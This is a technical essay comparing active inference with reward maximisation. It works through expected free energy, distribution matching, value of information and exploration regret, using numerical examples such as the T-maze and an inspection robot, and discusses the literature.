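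In a POMDP, the tie-break is the entropy of future states minus the ambiguity. It can favour a plan whose observations carry no information about states, although Da Costa and colleagues say that the chosen plans make observations maximally informative about them. A camera that always returns the same black picture has zero ambiguity, since its output is perfectly predictable. Suppose the robot can wait in one of four bays, chosen at random, with such a camera, or in one of two bays, chosen at random, with a camera that always shows which bay it is in. The tie-break is 1.39 for the first plan and 0.69 for the second, so the robot chooses the first and learns nothing about which bay it is in. If the rewards and preferences concern observations instead of states, the tie-break is exactly the epistemic value, and with equal rewards for all the pictures the robot chooses the second plan.

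### What each assumption does

The theorems assume known dynamics, a known reward function, exact inference, a finite horizon and β going to infinity. Only the last assumption concerns the difference between active inference and reward maximisation. The others are standard conditions for optimal planning, and a reward maximiser has difficulty without them too.

If the agent's model of the dynamics is wrong, it maximises reward under that model. For example, if the robot wrongly believes that the fast charger works only six times in ten, it values the hall at 0.6 and uses the corridor however large β is. Because it never visits the hall, it never discovers the error. The agent can learn the dynamics by treating them as another hidden state. Friston and colleagues note that, in the limit of large β, sophisticated inference then becomes Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, in which the agent's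 plans account for what it will learn. Such an agent is optimal on average over the worlds its prior allows for, but it may still do badly in the actual world.

If the reward function is unknown, the designer doesn't have the R needed to define C. Da Costa and colleagues describe how an agent that receives its reward as an observation can instead learn the probability of each reward in each state by counting. The agent then maximises an estimate of the reward. They warn that if the agent misjudges which state it was in, it credits the reward to the wrong state, and the estimate may never become accurate.

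Inexact inference can also prevent the agent from choosing the reward-maximising action. If the correct probability that the left socket is free is 0.4 and the robot's approximation gives 0.6, it turns left, and raising β makes it more confident in the wrong choice. Friston and colleagues call their belief updates exact because they do not treat dependent variables as independent, but Da Costa and colleagues say that the same scheme does not in general perform exact inference.

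The horizon has to be finite because backward induction starts from a last step. The bound on β also grows with T, so it is useless when T is infinite. Discounting the whole of G by a factor γ per step keeps the bound finite. The total entropy is then at most log |S| / (1 − γ), so β > log |S| / ((1 − γ)Δ) is enough, with Δ measured in discounted reward. For γ = 0.9, this condition is as demanding as the one for a horizon of ten steps. Discounting only the rewards does not work, because the entropies of infinitely many steps can still add up to an infinite total.

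A finite horizon must also be long enough for the task, because the agent is optimal only over the period it plans for. In one of Friston and colleagues' simulations, a rat has to reach a target near the centre of an eight-by-eight maze where some squares give mild shocks. The shortest path takes eight moves and at times leads away from the target. Rats that planned fewer than four moves ahead got stuck behind a barrier of shocks, while a rat that planned four ahead took the shortest path.

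In another simulation, a cue showed with 95 per cent reliability which arm of a maze held a reward, but visiting the cue carried a penalty of one nat. Following the cue gained 1.8 nats on average, so the visit was worthwhile on reward alone. A rat that planned two moves ahead visited the cue, while one that planned a single move ahead stayed at the start and learned nothing. Friston and colleagues present this as a contrast between sophisticated and unsophisticated agents. Since the two rats also planned to different depths, the comparison does not separate the benefit of the recursion from the benefit of looking further ahead.

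If β stays finite, the recursion still gives an optimal policy, but for a different reward. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, prove this for problems in which the agent makes observations before committing to a final action, and each observation incurs a penalty but doesn't change the hidden state. In these problems, minimising the recursive G is the same as solving the Bellman equation for reward plus expected information gain, with β fixed at 1. Cooper and Velasquez present the fixed weight as an advantage because it needs no tuning, but in their test problem with the lowest stakes, the agent gathers more information than the reward justifies.

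## Matching a distribution and maximising an expectation

At a high enough precision, the entropy term in expected free energy only breaks ties. At lower precision, it can change what the agent chooses. For a fully observed world, Da Costa and colleagues write the expected free energy of a plan a as

G(a) = KL[Q(s | a) ‖ C(s)] = − E[log C(s)] − H[Q(s | a)]

The expected log preference alone amounts to expected reward. The entropy term gives the agent a reason to keep its forecast as spread out as C is. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call the expected log preference an "evidence" objective and the full expression a "divergence" objective.

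### A machine that matches the preferences

Suppose there are two outcomes, and C gives the better one 0.7 and the worse one 0.3. The agent can choose among machines that deliver the better outcome with different probabilities:

| Chance of the better outcome | Expected log preference | Entropy | Divergence from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 | −0.441 | 0.325 | 0.116 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
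| 0.5 | −0.780 | 0.693 | 0.087 |
| 0.3 | −0.950 | 0.611 | 0.339 |
| 0 | −1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |

Expected log preference ranks a machine higher the more often it delivers the better outcome. The 70/30 machine is best by divergence, because its forecast is identical to C. An agent that minimises divergence has no reason to raise the probability of the better outcome above 0.7, which might limit over-optimisation. But it would also choose a machine that delivers the worse outcome 70 per cent of the time over one that always delivers the better outcome.

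Millidge and his co-authors show the same contrast in a simulation, where they fitted a forecast to a desired distribution with two peaks. When they maximised expected log preference, the forecast narrowed to a spike at the higher peak, whereas when they minimised the divergence, it matched the desired distribution almost exactly. They note that the two objectives coincide if the desired distribution is a very sharp peak, which is the limit that the theorems about reward maximisation use.

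At any finite precision, C gives every outcome some probability, so a machine that matches C exactly scores better than one that always produces the best outcome. Doubling the precision changes C to about 0.84 and 0.16, which are then the ideal machine's odds. Above 2.4 times the original precision, the machine that always produces the best outcome scores better than the 70/30 machine, but still worse than one that matches the new C.

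### Where the randomness comes from

The entropy in G is that of the outcomes forecast under a single plan, so randomness improves the score only if it comes from the environment, not from the agent's choice between plans. Suppose the agent has two buttons, one that always gives the better outcome and one that always gives the worse. Their scores are 0.357 and 1.204, where lower is better. Pressing the first button 70 per cent of the time would produce outcomes in the proportions of C. But active inference averages the scores of the two plans, which gives 0.611, so always pressing the first button is better.

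If the agent samples its action with probabilities proportional to exp(−G), it presses the first button 70 per cent of the time. This comes from the policy-entropy term, which control as inference also has.

Millidge and his co-authors use divergence objectives to explain probability matching, which psychologists observe in human choices. If one option wins 90 per cent of the time and another wins 10 per cent, people often choose the second about 10 per cent of the time, although they would win more by never choosing it. They claim that minimising a divergence produces exactly this behaviour, but that depends on C. If the agent scores each option separately and C assigns a probability of 0.9 to winning, the first option matches C and the agent always takes it. If the agent instead scores the overall chance of winning when it mixes the options, choosing the first nine times in ten wins 82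 per cent of the time, so that mixture minimises the divergence only if C assigns a probability of exactly 0.82 to winning.

When the state is hidden and the preferences concern observations, the agent's choice also depends on how its model represents the machine's randomness. If the model represents it as a hidden ticket that the machine draws and the outcome reveals, ambiguity and G are both 0, and the agent chooses the 70/30 machine. If the model represents it as noise in the observation, ambiguity and G are both 0.611, and the agent takes the certain outcome, even though the forecast of outcomes is the same. Gottwald and Braun describe a similar reversal in a choice between a certain and a random action. They conclude that active inference in its popular form matches the desired distribution only when ambiguity is small, and ask whether stating preferences as a distribution is a good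 idea.

Ambiguity cannot be negative when observations are discrete, so with exact inference G is an upper bound on the divergence over observations. Millidge and his co-authors write that this holds only when information gain exceeds the entropy of the observations, but their own equation implies that it holds when information gain does not exceed that entropy, which is always the case for discrete observations. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, treats action as minimising a divergence under constraints instead of using expected free energy. His criterion differs from an expected free energy by an entropy term.

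### Why no reward on outcomes gives the same ranking

According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences between lotteries fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The matching agent satisfies the first three, because the divergence gives each lottery a single number that varies smoothly with the probabilities. It violates independence, which requires an agent that prefers lottery A to lottery B to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

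The matching agent prefers the better outcome to the worse one when each is certain, with scores of 0.357 and 1.204 (lower is better). Suppose it gets the better outcome with probability 0.7 whatever it does, and chooses which outcome it gets otherwise. Independence requires it to choose the better outcome again, which would make that outcome certain. The agent chooses the worse one, because the resulting 70/30 lottery matches its target distribution.

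It follows that no reward on outcomes can reproduce the agent's ranking. Let the rewards be u₁ for the better outcome and u₂ for the worse. To rank the machine above the certain better outcome, we need

0.7u₁ + 0.3u₂ > u₁

which holds only if u₂ is greater than u₁. But the agent also prefers the better outcome for certain to the worse one for certain, which requires u₁ to be greater than u₂.

This can lead to odd behaviour. Suppose the machine shows the agent which outcome it has drawn and offers to draw again for a very small fee. If the agent considers only the next draw, it accepts every time, whichever outcome it holds, because a new draw scores 0 and either known outcome scores more. A reward maximiser would stop as soon as it held the better outcome.

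Violating independence can be reasonable. In an example by the economist Mark Machina (1989), a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. A defender of expected utility can reply that getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it because the mother chose that child. If the outcomes include the procedure, a utility function can represent her preference.

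In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) extended the axioms to decisions over time. The reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. They proved that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary, can represent preferences over histories if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth. The fifth axiom concerns how preferences between two futures change when the same step comes before both. A matching agent's preferences over outcomes violate independence, so the reward hypothesis does not hold for them.

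In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed a different limitation. Some sets of acceptable policies, and some rankings of policies or trajectories, fit no reward that depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and can turn clockwise or anticlockwise in each. Its designer accepts any policy that turns the same way in both. Under any such reward, the returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the reward cannot rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. Including the robot's last turn in the state solves this. Remembering past outcomes does not help the matching agent, because its difficulty arises with a single outcome.

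### Rewards that depend on the forecast

A reward can reproduce the matching agent's ranking of plans if it depends on the forecast instead of the outcome. The designer can set the reward for choosing plan a to −KL[Q(s | a) ‖ C(s)]. The one-step version is an ordinary reward for taking an action in a state if the problem is an MDP with known dynamics, and a reward on beliefs if it is a POMDP.

The drawback is that such a reward depends on how the environment works as well as on what the agent wants. Suppose a mechanic improves the 70/30 machine so that it delivers the better outcome 90 per cent of the time. The designer then has to lower the reward for using it from 0 to −0.116 to keep the ranking.

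Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, worked with the share of time d(s) that a policy spends in each state. Expected reward, Σ d(s)R(s), is linear in these shares, while the divergence from C is a convex function of them. They turned convex problems into a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the reward. For the divergence, one suitable reward is, up to a constant,

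R(s) = log C(s) − log d(s)

If the agent spends 90 per cent of its time in the first of two states and C assigns that state a probability of 0.7, the rewards are −0.25 for the first state and 1.10 for the second. The agent therefore visits the second state more often. When its time is divided 70/30, both rewards are zero. A fixed reward of zero would not keep the agent at that split, since every policy would be optimal. The reward has to keep changing with what the agent does, and the agent's average behaviour over many rounds approaches the solution.

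This method also takes into account how the agent randomises between actions. With the two buttons, the agent would learn to press the first one 70 per cent of the time, whereas an agent that minimises G would always press it. A convex objective over visited states is therefore another kind of matching and does not always reproduce the ranking by G.

Conversely, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, obtain expected reward from a divergence by choosing a target proportional to exp(R(s)) × Q(s | a). The forecast Q(s | a) in the target cancels the entropy term, leaving only the reward. This target changes with the plan, just as the reward for matching changes with the forecast.

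### Kuhn's bridge from expected utility

Some proponents of active inference claim that it includes expected utility theory as a special case. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, write that it "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines this claim from the perspective of economics. His examples include a maze that tests whether agents seek information and a paraglider who must choose a mountain.

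The lower mountain is 1 km high, and the paraglider reaches the top with probability 0.6. The higher one is 1.5 km high, and he reaches the top with probability 0.4. If he fails, he ends up in a chasm at height zero. The reward is the height in kilometres. Economists allow an agent's utility to be a curved function of the reward, and Kuhn uses powers of the height. The last two columns of the table show the square root and the square.

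| Climb | Expected height | Entropy | Expected √height | Expected height² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower mountain | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Higher mountain | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

Both climbs have the same expected height and entropy, so an active inference agent with preferences proportional to exp(height) is indifferent between them, as is an agent whose utility is linear in height. A risk-averse agent, whose utility flattens out as height increases, prefers the lower mountain, and a risk-loving agent prefers the higher one.

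The example refutes the claim that active inference with the raw reward covers every expected utility agent. But if a designer replaces height with its square root in C, the active inference agent also prefers the lower mountain. Kuhn considers this option and objects that agent-specific utility functions seem irreconcilable with the physicalist philosophy behind active inference. The objection is philosophical and doesn't affect the mathematics, where C is already specific to an agent.

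An agent that minimises expected free energy can be risk-loving, which also casts doubt on Da Costa and colleagues' description of expected free energy as risk-averse and expected reward as not. Economists call an agent risk-averse if it prefers receiving a gamble's average for certain to taking the gamble. In the earlier choice between a certain reward of 1 and an even gamble between 2 and 0, the expected log preferences are equal, so the gamble's entropy of 0.693 makes the agent prefer it at every β.

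They acknowledge that a designer can make a reward maximiser avoid losses by changing the reward, for example by counting a loss of 1,000 as −1,001. They object that nothing determines whether the value should be −1,001 or −1,005. But the designer has to make the same kind of decision about the precision and the shape of C.

Kuhn then tries to derive active inference from expected utility by limiting how much the agent can deliberate. In information-theoretic bounded rationality, deliberation changes a prior distribution P into a new distribution Q, and the cost is the divergence between them. Kuhn applies this to future states. For a utility function U, the agent maximises

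E[U(s)] − (1/β) KL[Q(s | a) ‖ P(s | a)]

where the average is over Q. As in the training of language models with a KL penalty, the best Q is proportional to P(s | a) exp(βU(s)). Kuhn takes this as the preference distribution, assumes that it does not depend on the action, and substitutes it back into the objective. The result is the divergence from predicted to preferred states, so he concludes that the bounded agent and the active inference agent are the same in an MDP.

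The derivation treats the normaliser Z(a) = Σ P(s | a) exp(βU(s)) as a constant and drops a term in log P(s | a), although both depend on the action. If we keep them, the highest value of the objective for an action is log Z(a) / β. With β = 1 and U equal to log C, the certain better outcome scores log 0.7, or −0.357, and the 70/30 machine scores log 0.58, or −0.545. The bounded agent therefore takes the certain outcome, whereas the matching agent takes the machine. The equivalence depends on assuming the same fixed preference distribution for every action.

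Gottwald and Braun apply the same deliberation cost differently, and in their example deliberation changes only the distribution over actions, much as in control as inference with fixed dynamics. This seems more natural, because thinking harder can change which machine the agent chooses but not how the machine's coin lands. The resulting agent has no incentive to match a distribution of outcomes.

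For a POMDP, Kuhn obtains a divergence over both states and observations, which equals G minus the ambiguity. With exact inference, this is the divergence between predicted and preferred observations. Leaving out the ambiguity can reverse a choice, though Kuhn describes the resulting agent as only slightly different from active inference. If the 70/30 machine's randomness is observation noise, the machine scores 0 under Kuhn's objective and 0.611 under G.

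### Matching as a goal for organisms that persist

Da Costa, Zhao and their co-authors defend active inference as a description of physical agents. They assume that the agent and its environment form a random process with countably many possible paths, and that the path of the external states determines everything the agent observes and does. From this they derive that the probability of a course of action is exp(−G), where the C in G is the distribution of external states and observations given the agent's history.

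The derivation is a use of Bayes' rule. Since the external path s determines the action a, P(s) = P(a) P(s | a), and so

log P(s | a) − log P(s) = − log P(a)

The average of the left side is the divergence from the predicted to the "preferred" paths. There is no ambiguity term, because the external path also determines the observations. An action that the agent takes with probability 0.25 therefore has a G of log 4, or 1.39, whatever the agent's preferences.

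The C in this result describes what happens to the agent, including the effects of its own choices. Da Costa and his co-authors infer that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit preferences. The derivation cannot favour matching over maximising, because an agent that always gets the better outcome has a C that gives that outcome a probability of 1, and so it matches its C too.

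Hafner and colleagues make a more substantial case for matching. An agent that only minimises surprise can settle in a monotonous situation where it has nothing left to predict. In their framework, the agent instead matches its model of the world, which leads it to seek inputs in proportion to how well that kind of model can predict them. They call the resulting range of situations a niche. A more flexible model gives the agent a larger niche, which they expect to make it more adaptable. Their paper includes no experiments. They say active inference differs from their objective because it maximises the probability of inputs, which leads to smaller niches when some inputs are noisier than others.

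This is a good reason for an agent with no particular task to seek variety, but a less convincing reason for an organism to match the range of conditions in which it lives. Suppose a person's temperature varies around 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees, and C is the bell curve that describes this variation. A body that reduced the standard deviation to 0.1 would have a divergence from C of 0.92 nats, so matching favours the less steady body, even though the steadier one has a higher expected log preference. The person can survive at either level of variation, so survival alone does not show that the variation is part of the goal.

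## Information gain as an end and as a means to reward

An active inference agent values information for its own sake. A reward maximiser also gathers information, but only when it expects acting on it to bring more reward. The usual test case is a T-shaped maze, where several active inference papers claim that a reward maximiser passes up information it needs.

### The T-maze

One arm of the maze holds a reward and the other a punishment, and both arrangements are equally likely. A cue at the foot of the maze shows where the reward is. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. In the standard version, it cannot leave an arm after entering it. The best plan is to read the cue and then enter the arm it indicates.

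According to *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021), a purely goal-directed agent would skip the cue and go straight to one of the arms. A 2022 book chapter by Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, which Kuhn quotes, describes an expected utility agent that "does not care about the information inferred" and has no preference between staying in the middle and visiting the cue.

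Kuhn replies with a calculation. If the reward is 1 and the punishment −1, entering an arm at random has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Reading the cue and then following it has an expected value of 1. An agent that maximises expected reward over both moves therefore reads the cue even without a bonus for information.

The reply is correct for an agent that anticipates its own learning, but the claim it answers is true of weaker planners. An agent that looks one move ahead finds no reward at the cue, and an agent that compares fixed action sequences values "cue, then left" at 0, as with the three-armed gambling machine. *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part I* (2023) makes only the narrower claim that an agent with a greedy policy does badly.

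An information bonus is not always enough for the weaker planner either. *Active Inference: A method for Phenotyping Agency in AI systems?* (2026) describes an agent that plans one move ahead, and attributes its choice of the cue to the one bit (0.69 nats) the cue supplies. But entering an arm supplies the same bit, since finding cheese or a shock also reveals where the cheese is. With log preferences of 1 for cheese, −1 for a shock and 0 for the cue's signals, the cue and the arms have the same expected free energy. The agent prefers the cue only if the shock is worse than the cheese is good, or if the arms are less informative. For example, entering an arm yields only 0.37 nats if the correct arm gives cheese nine times in ten and the wrong arm one time in ten.

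In their paper on active inference as a model of agency, Da Costa and colleagues use a maze where the agent can leave a wrong arm. Their active inference agent reads the cue and ends with 1,000 dollars for certain. An agent that goes straight to an arm has an even chance of 2,000 dollars or nothing, so both plans average 1,000 dollars and a risk-neutral reward maximiser is indifferent between them. Kuhn points out that a risk-averse reward maximiser prefers the cue. If utility is the square root of the reward in thousands of dollars, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.71 and the cue has a utility of 1. The preference for the cue can therefore come from risk aversion, even if the agent doesn't value information for its own sake.

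### What information is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the amount of reward that a decision maker would give up to have it. Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, defined it for a clairvoyant who removes all uncertainty. Wei uses an extension to imperfect observations. Let b be the present belief, bₒ the belief after observation o, and R(b, a) the expected reward of action a under belief b. The value of the observation is

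Σ P(o) maxₐ R(bₒ, a) − maxₐ R(b, a)

The value of information is the expected reward of choosing an action after an observation, minus the expected reward of choosing before it. It is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the observation.

Information gain in nats measures something else. Take the inspection robot from the discussion of the complete class theorem, which loses 3 for passing a dirty room and 1 for calling a cleaner to a clean one, and whose camera is right 80 per cent of the time. What a picture is worth to it depends on how likely it thought dirt was beforehand:

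| Prior probability of dirt | Information gain (nats) | Value of the picture (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.16 | 0 |

At 0.70 the robot will call the cleaner whatever the picture shows, so the picture has no value to it, even though it gives the robot more information than the picture at 0.25, which does have value. Doubling both costs would double the right-hand column and leave the middle column unchanged.

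### Information gain as a substitute for foresight

Wei asks how much reward an agent loses by minimising expected free energy, and compares three planners:

| Planner | Reward at each step | Beliefs it plans with |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes optimal | Expected reward | Updated after each future observation |
| Open-loop | Expected reward | Predicted forward without observations |
| Expected free energy | Expected reward plus information gain | Predicted forward without observations |

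Engineers call control without feedback "open-loop". All three agents update their beliefs as they act, but only the Bayes optimal agent accounts for these updates when it plans. The difference between its values and the open-loop planner's extends Howard's value of information to many steps. In the T-maze, the open-loop planner values every plan at 0, while the Bayes optimal planner values the cue at 1.

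Wei proves that the advantage of anticipating the next observation lies between zero and

(R_max / (1 − γ)) × √(2 × information gain)

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value and γ is the discount factor. An observation that teaches the agent nothing is therefore worth nothing. There is no such guarantee in the other direction, as the robot at 0.70 illustrates. Expected free energy uses this connection by paying the open-loop planner for information that it does not know it will use.

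The main theorem bounds the expected return that each agent loses, compared with the Bayes optimal policy:

Open-loop: ε/(1 − γ) + (k + 1)γR_max I/(1 − γ)²

Expected free energy: the same bound, minus (k + 1)I/(1 − γ)

Here I is the average information gain per step under the Bayes optimal policy. k is an upper bound on how much more often the other agents visit any combination of belief and action than the Bayes optimal agent does. ε is the average shortfall of the Bayes optimal agent's actions under the open-loop planner's values. The epistemic term lowers the bound, and Wei concludes that expected free energy approximates the Bayes optimal policy in this sense.

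The improvement is small. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the factor that multiplies (k + 1)I falls from 90 to 80. With γ = 0.99, it falls by one per cent. Lowering the upper bound on the loss also does not prove that the loss itself is lower.

The assumptions are strong, as Wei acknowledges. One is that every action yields at least 2 nats of information at every belief the agents reach. The proof needs this to replace √(2x) with x, which is valid only when x ≥ 2. An observation with two possible values yields at most 0.69 nats, and 2 nats requires at least eight possible values, so the theorem does not cover the T-maze. Even when the assumption holds, with γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, both bounds exceed 300, while the returns of any two policies differ by at most 20. The theorem helps explain what the epistemic term does, but a designer cannot use it to predict how well a particular agent will perform.

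### Being certain and becoming certain

Adding information gain changes which beliefs the agent wants to have. Expected reward is linear in the belief, and it follows that the Bayes optimal value function is convex: on average, the agent never does worse for knowing more. Information gain is

H[P(o | b, a)] − Σ P(s′ | b, a) H[P(o | s′)]

Information gain is concave in the agent's belief, because the entropy in the first term is concave and the second term is linear. It is highest when the agent has the most left to learn and zero when the agent is certain. The agent earns the reward by becoming certain, which it can do only if it starts out uncertain.

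Suppose the T-maze has a button that reshuffles the reward and the punishment. Each move carries a penalty of 0.1, β is 1, and an active inference agent takes into account what it will learn when it plans. After reading the cue, it can press the button and read the cue again. These two moves carry a total penalty of 0.2 but gain 0.69 nats of information, so the agent repeats them until it has just enough time left to collect the reward. A reward maximiser never presses the button after reading the cue.

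Wei warns that, in general, information can distract the agent from its task. The risk applies especially to sophisticated inference, which already plans over future beliefs. Its pragmatic value alone would give the Bayes optimal policy, so that value already fully accounts for what information is worth, and the information term is added on top. In T-maze simulations by Friston and colleagues, the agent that did not plan over future beliefs underestimated the cue's informational value. It stopped visiting the cue a few trials earlier than the sophisticated agent and in that respect did better.

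Wei advises designers to choose the preferences so that total reward outweighs total information. A nat is worth 1/β units of reward, so a large enough β is sufficient in a given problem, such as one above about 3.5 with the reshuffling button. Designers can instead reward low uncertainty itself, as in "active sensing" problems, where the reward is minus the entropy of the belief after the next observation, which is a convex function of the belief. An agent that has read the cue would then lose 0.69 nats by pressing the button, and the next look would only restore what it had.

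### A fixed price for information

Cooper and Velasquez reach a more favourable conclusion about leaving the weight alone. Their equivalence result, mentioned earlier, concerns ρ-POMDPs, which are POMDPs with an additional reward ρ that depends on the agent's belief. If each observation costs c and information has weight w, the values of observing again and of committing to a final action are

V(observe) = −c + w × information gain + E[V at the next belief]

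V(commit) = expected reward of the final action

with the agent taking the better option at each belief. The recursive G corresponds to w = 1, and the proof only has to reverse its sign, because the recursion already contains the information gain.

The result extends to problems where the agent also moves around, as long as neither moving nor observing changes the hidden state. This covers scans and non-destructive tests but not biopsies or drilling.

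The table below shows each planner's success rate and average reward per episode in the experiments. All the planners use the same search and differ only in w.

| Problem | w = 0 | w = 1 | w tuned for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (four conditions, two tests) | 89.2%, −2.37 | 97.1%, −1.50 | 99.3%, −3.63 |
| Bandit (find the best of four arms) | 69.6%, 5.65 | 87.3%, 6.27 | 99.8%, 3.78 |
| Tileworld, 6×6 | 73.7%, −21.47 | 72.8%, −21.13 | 98.4%, −24.31 |
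| Two-state test problem | 90.5%, 0.49 | 97.1%, 0.39 | 99.9%, −0.40 |

Reward is lower in the right-hand column because Cooper and Velasquez tuned its weights, 50 or 100, for success. In their sweep, the best weights for reward on these four problems were 0.5 or 1.

A larger version of Tileworld has an 8×8 grid with one hidden target. Each scan subtracts 1 from the reward and reports, with 80 per cent accuracy, which half of the grid contains the target. A correct final guess adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 50. The agent with no bonus found the target in 2.5 per cent of episodes, the agent with w = 1 in 66.5 per cent, and the agent with w = 100 in 98.0 per cent.

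The agent with no bonus fails because it looks only two steps ahead. Two scans that agree raise the probability of the best cell from 1/64 to 0.04, which improves the expected result of a guess by 1.5, but the scans carry a penalty of 2. The agent therefore guesses at once and is right about as often as chance. Four scans would improve the result by 5.2 for a penalty of 4, so a reward maximiser that looked four scans ahead would start scanning without a bonus. On the 6×6 grid, the improvement from two scans already exceeds their penalty, and the bonus makes almost no difference. As in Wei's account, the information-gain bonus here compensates for a short planning horizon.

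The agent over-explores in the two-state problem, where a correct guess adds 1 to the reward, a wrong guess subtracts 1, and each look subtracts 0.1. With the bonus (w = 1), it looked 5.6 times on average, compared with 3.2 times without it. The extra looks made its guesses more accurate, but they reduced the reward by more than the added accuracy increased it. In a simulated inspection of eight components, the bonus also raised diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0 to 87.9 per cent, but lowered the average reward from −17.85 to −20.60.

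Cooper and Velasquez also generated 100 two-state problems at random and counted how often w = 1 came close to the best reward. It did so in 9 per cent when the agent planned one step ahead, 22 per cent at two steps and 32 per cent at three. They emphasise that the share rises as the agent plans further ahead. But even at three steps, w = 1 did not come close in about two thirds of the problems, so it is hard to recommend as a fixed weight without a check.

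### Whether any tuning remains

The claim that active inference removes the tuning "entirely" depends on the units of reward. Cooper and Velasquez argue that the weight must be 1 because both terms are in nats. But they put the benchmark's rewards directly into the equations, so one point of reward counts as one nat. This is a choice of β that does not follow from the variational mathematics. Recording the same rewards in cents instead of euros would change how much reward the agent gives up for information.

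Cooper and Velasquez's sweep of the weights shows how large the effect can be. Setting w to 100 has the same effect on choices as keeping w at 1 and dividing every reward and cost by 100. If the bandit's rewards and costs had been recorded in hundreds, the "untuned" agent would therefore have made about 12.4 inspections instead of 5.2, and its reward in the original units would have fallen from 6.27 to 3.78. They find that changing from nats to bits, which alters the weight by a factor of 1.44, hardly matters, but reward scales can differ by far more than that.

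Choosing how sharp to make the preference distribution C is the same task as tuning a weight between reward and information gain. A defender of active inference can consistently say that its preferences are log probabilities and so have no arbitrary scale, but the designer then has to specify those probabilities exactly.

*Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) keeps the weight on information gain adjustable and derives the condition that, in each round, some action's weighted information gain must be at least as large as its expected cost. If the agent picks the action with the best balance of the two, a measure of its regret in that round (the cost it predicts minus the expected cost in the true state) is at most the weight times the information gained. The total information gained cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's initial belief, so these regrets sum to at most the largest weight times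 that entropy. The condition becomes harder to meet as the agent learns, because less information remains to be gained.

### Learning how the world works

So far the agent has known the dynamics and been uncertain only about the state. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study an agent that must learn the transition probabilities over many episodes. They measure its regret, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the dynamics and acted optimally. If regret grows linearly with the number of episodes, the agent never stops making mistakes that lose reward.

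An agent that explores well gives each action the benefit of the doubt, by adding a margin to its estimated value that covers the likely estimation error. This error shrinks as 1/√N after N trials. The expected information gain about the transition probabilities, which the active inference literature calls novelty, shrinks as 1/N. For an action with two possible results that are about equally likely:

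| Trials | Typical error in the probability | Novelty (nats) | Square root of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |

Novelty soon becomes far too small to offset the error in estimated value. Suppose a familiar action succeeds half the time and a new one 60 per cent of the time, but the new one has by chance succeeded in only 11 of 25 trials. Its estimated value is 0.44 and its novelty about 0.02. The total of 0.46 is below 0.5, so a greedy agent goes back to the familiar action. It then collects no more data on the new action, whose estimated value and novelty therefore stay the same.

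Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this can happen with a constant probability whatever fixed weight the agent gives to novelty, and that the resulting regret is linear. The weight would have to grow with the square root of the number of episodes to avoid this.

The standard active inference agent has linear regret for two further reasons. It samples its actions with a fixed precision, so it keeps choosing bad actions at some minimum rate. It also values information about the next state, and a random environment always provides more of this information. Valuing it causes linear regret even in an agent that already knows the true dynamics and rewards.

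The corrected agent, "calibrated AIF", multiplies the square root of novelty by the range of the values at stake and a logarithmic factor, then adds a smaller term. The square root and the range come from Pinsker's inequality, which states that if the divergence between two distributions is D nats, the averages of a function under them differ by at most its range times √(D/2). In the example, the square root of novelty is about 0.14, which is enough on its own to raise the new action to 0.58, so the agent tries it again. The amount of reward equivalent to one nat then grows as √N, so no constant β can have the same effect.

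With this correction, regret grows only as the square root of the number of steps. But for a fixed reward, the guarantee is still weaker than that of Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning method that calculates its margin for that specific reward. It is weaker by a factor of up to the square root of the number of states an action can lead to. Kandemir and Çelikok conclude that information seeking reduces reward before the correction and still has no advantage once the correction is made.

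The ranking changes if somebody chooses a new goal for each episode after looking at the agent's data. Suppose an action has 20 equally likely results and the agent has tried it 100 times. If the goal rewards ten results chosen in advance, the errors in the agent's estimated probabilities largely cancel, and its estimate of the expected reward is typically off by about 0.05. If the goal rewards only the results whose probabilities the agent has underestimated, the errors add up to about 0.17. A margin calculated for one fixed reward is too narrow for an error this large, so the regret of Bayes-UCBVI becomes almost linear on some problems. Calibrated AIF with a uniform prior keeps its square-root regret because novelty covers the whole distribution of results.

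Agents that set their own goals from experience, such as an organism whose set points adapt to its history, are in a similar position. The advantage is over margins calculated for a single reward, and other methods that cover the whole distribution share it. Kandemir and Çelikok note that the two agents differ in their priors as well as their margins. An agent that treated past goals as evidence about the world could do better still, since an adversary's choice of goal reveals something about the dynamics. Active inference cannot use this evidence because its preferences are fixed inputs.

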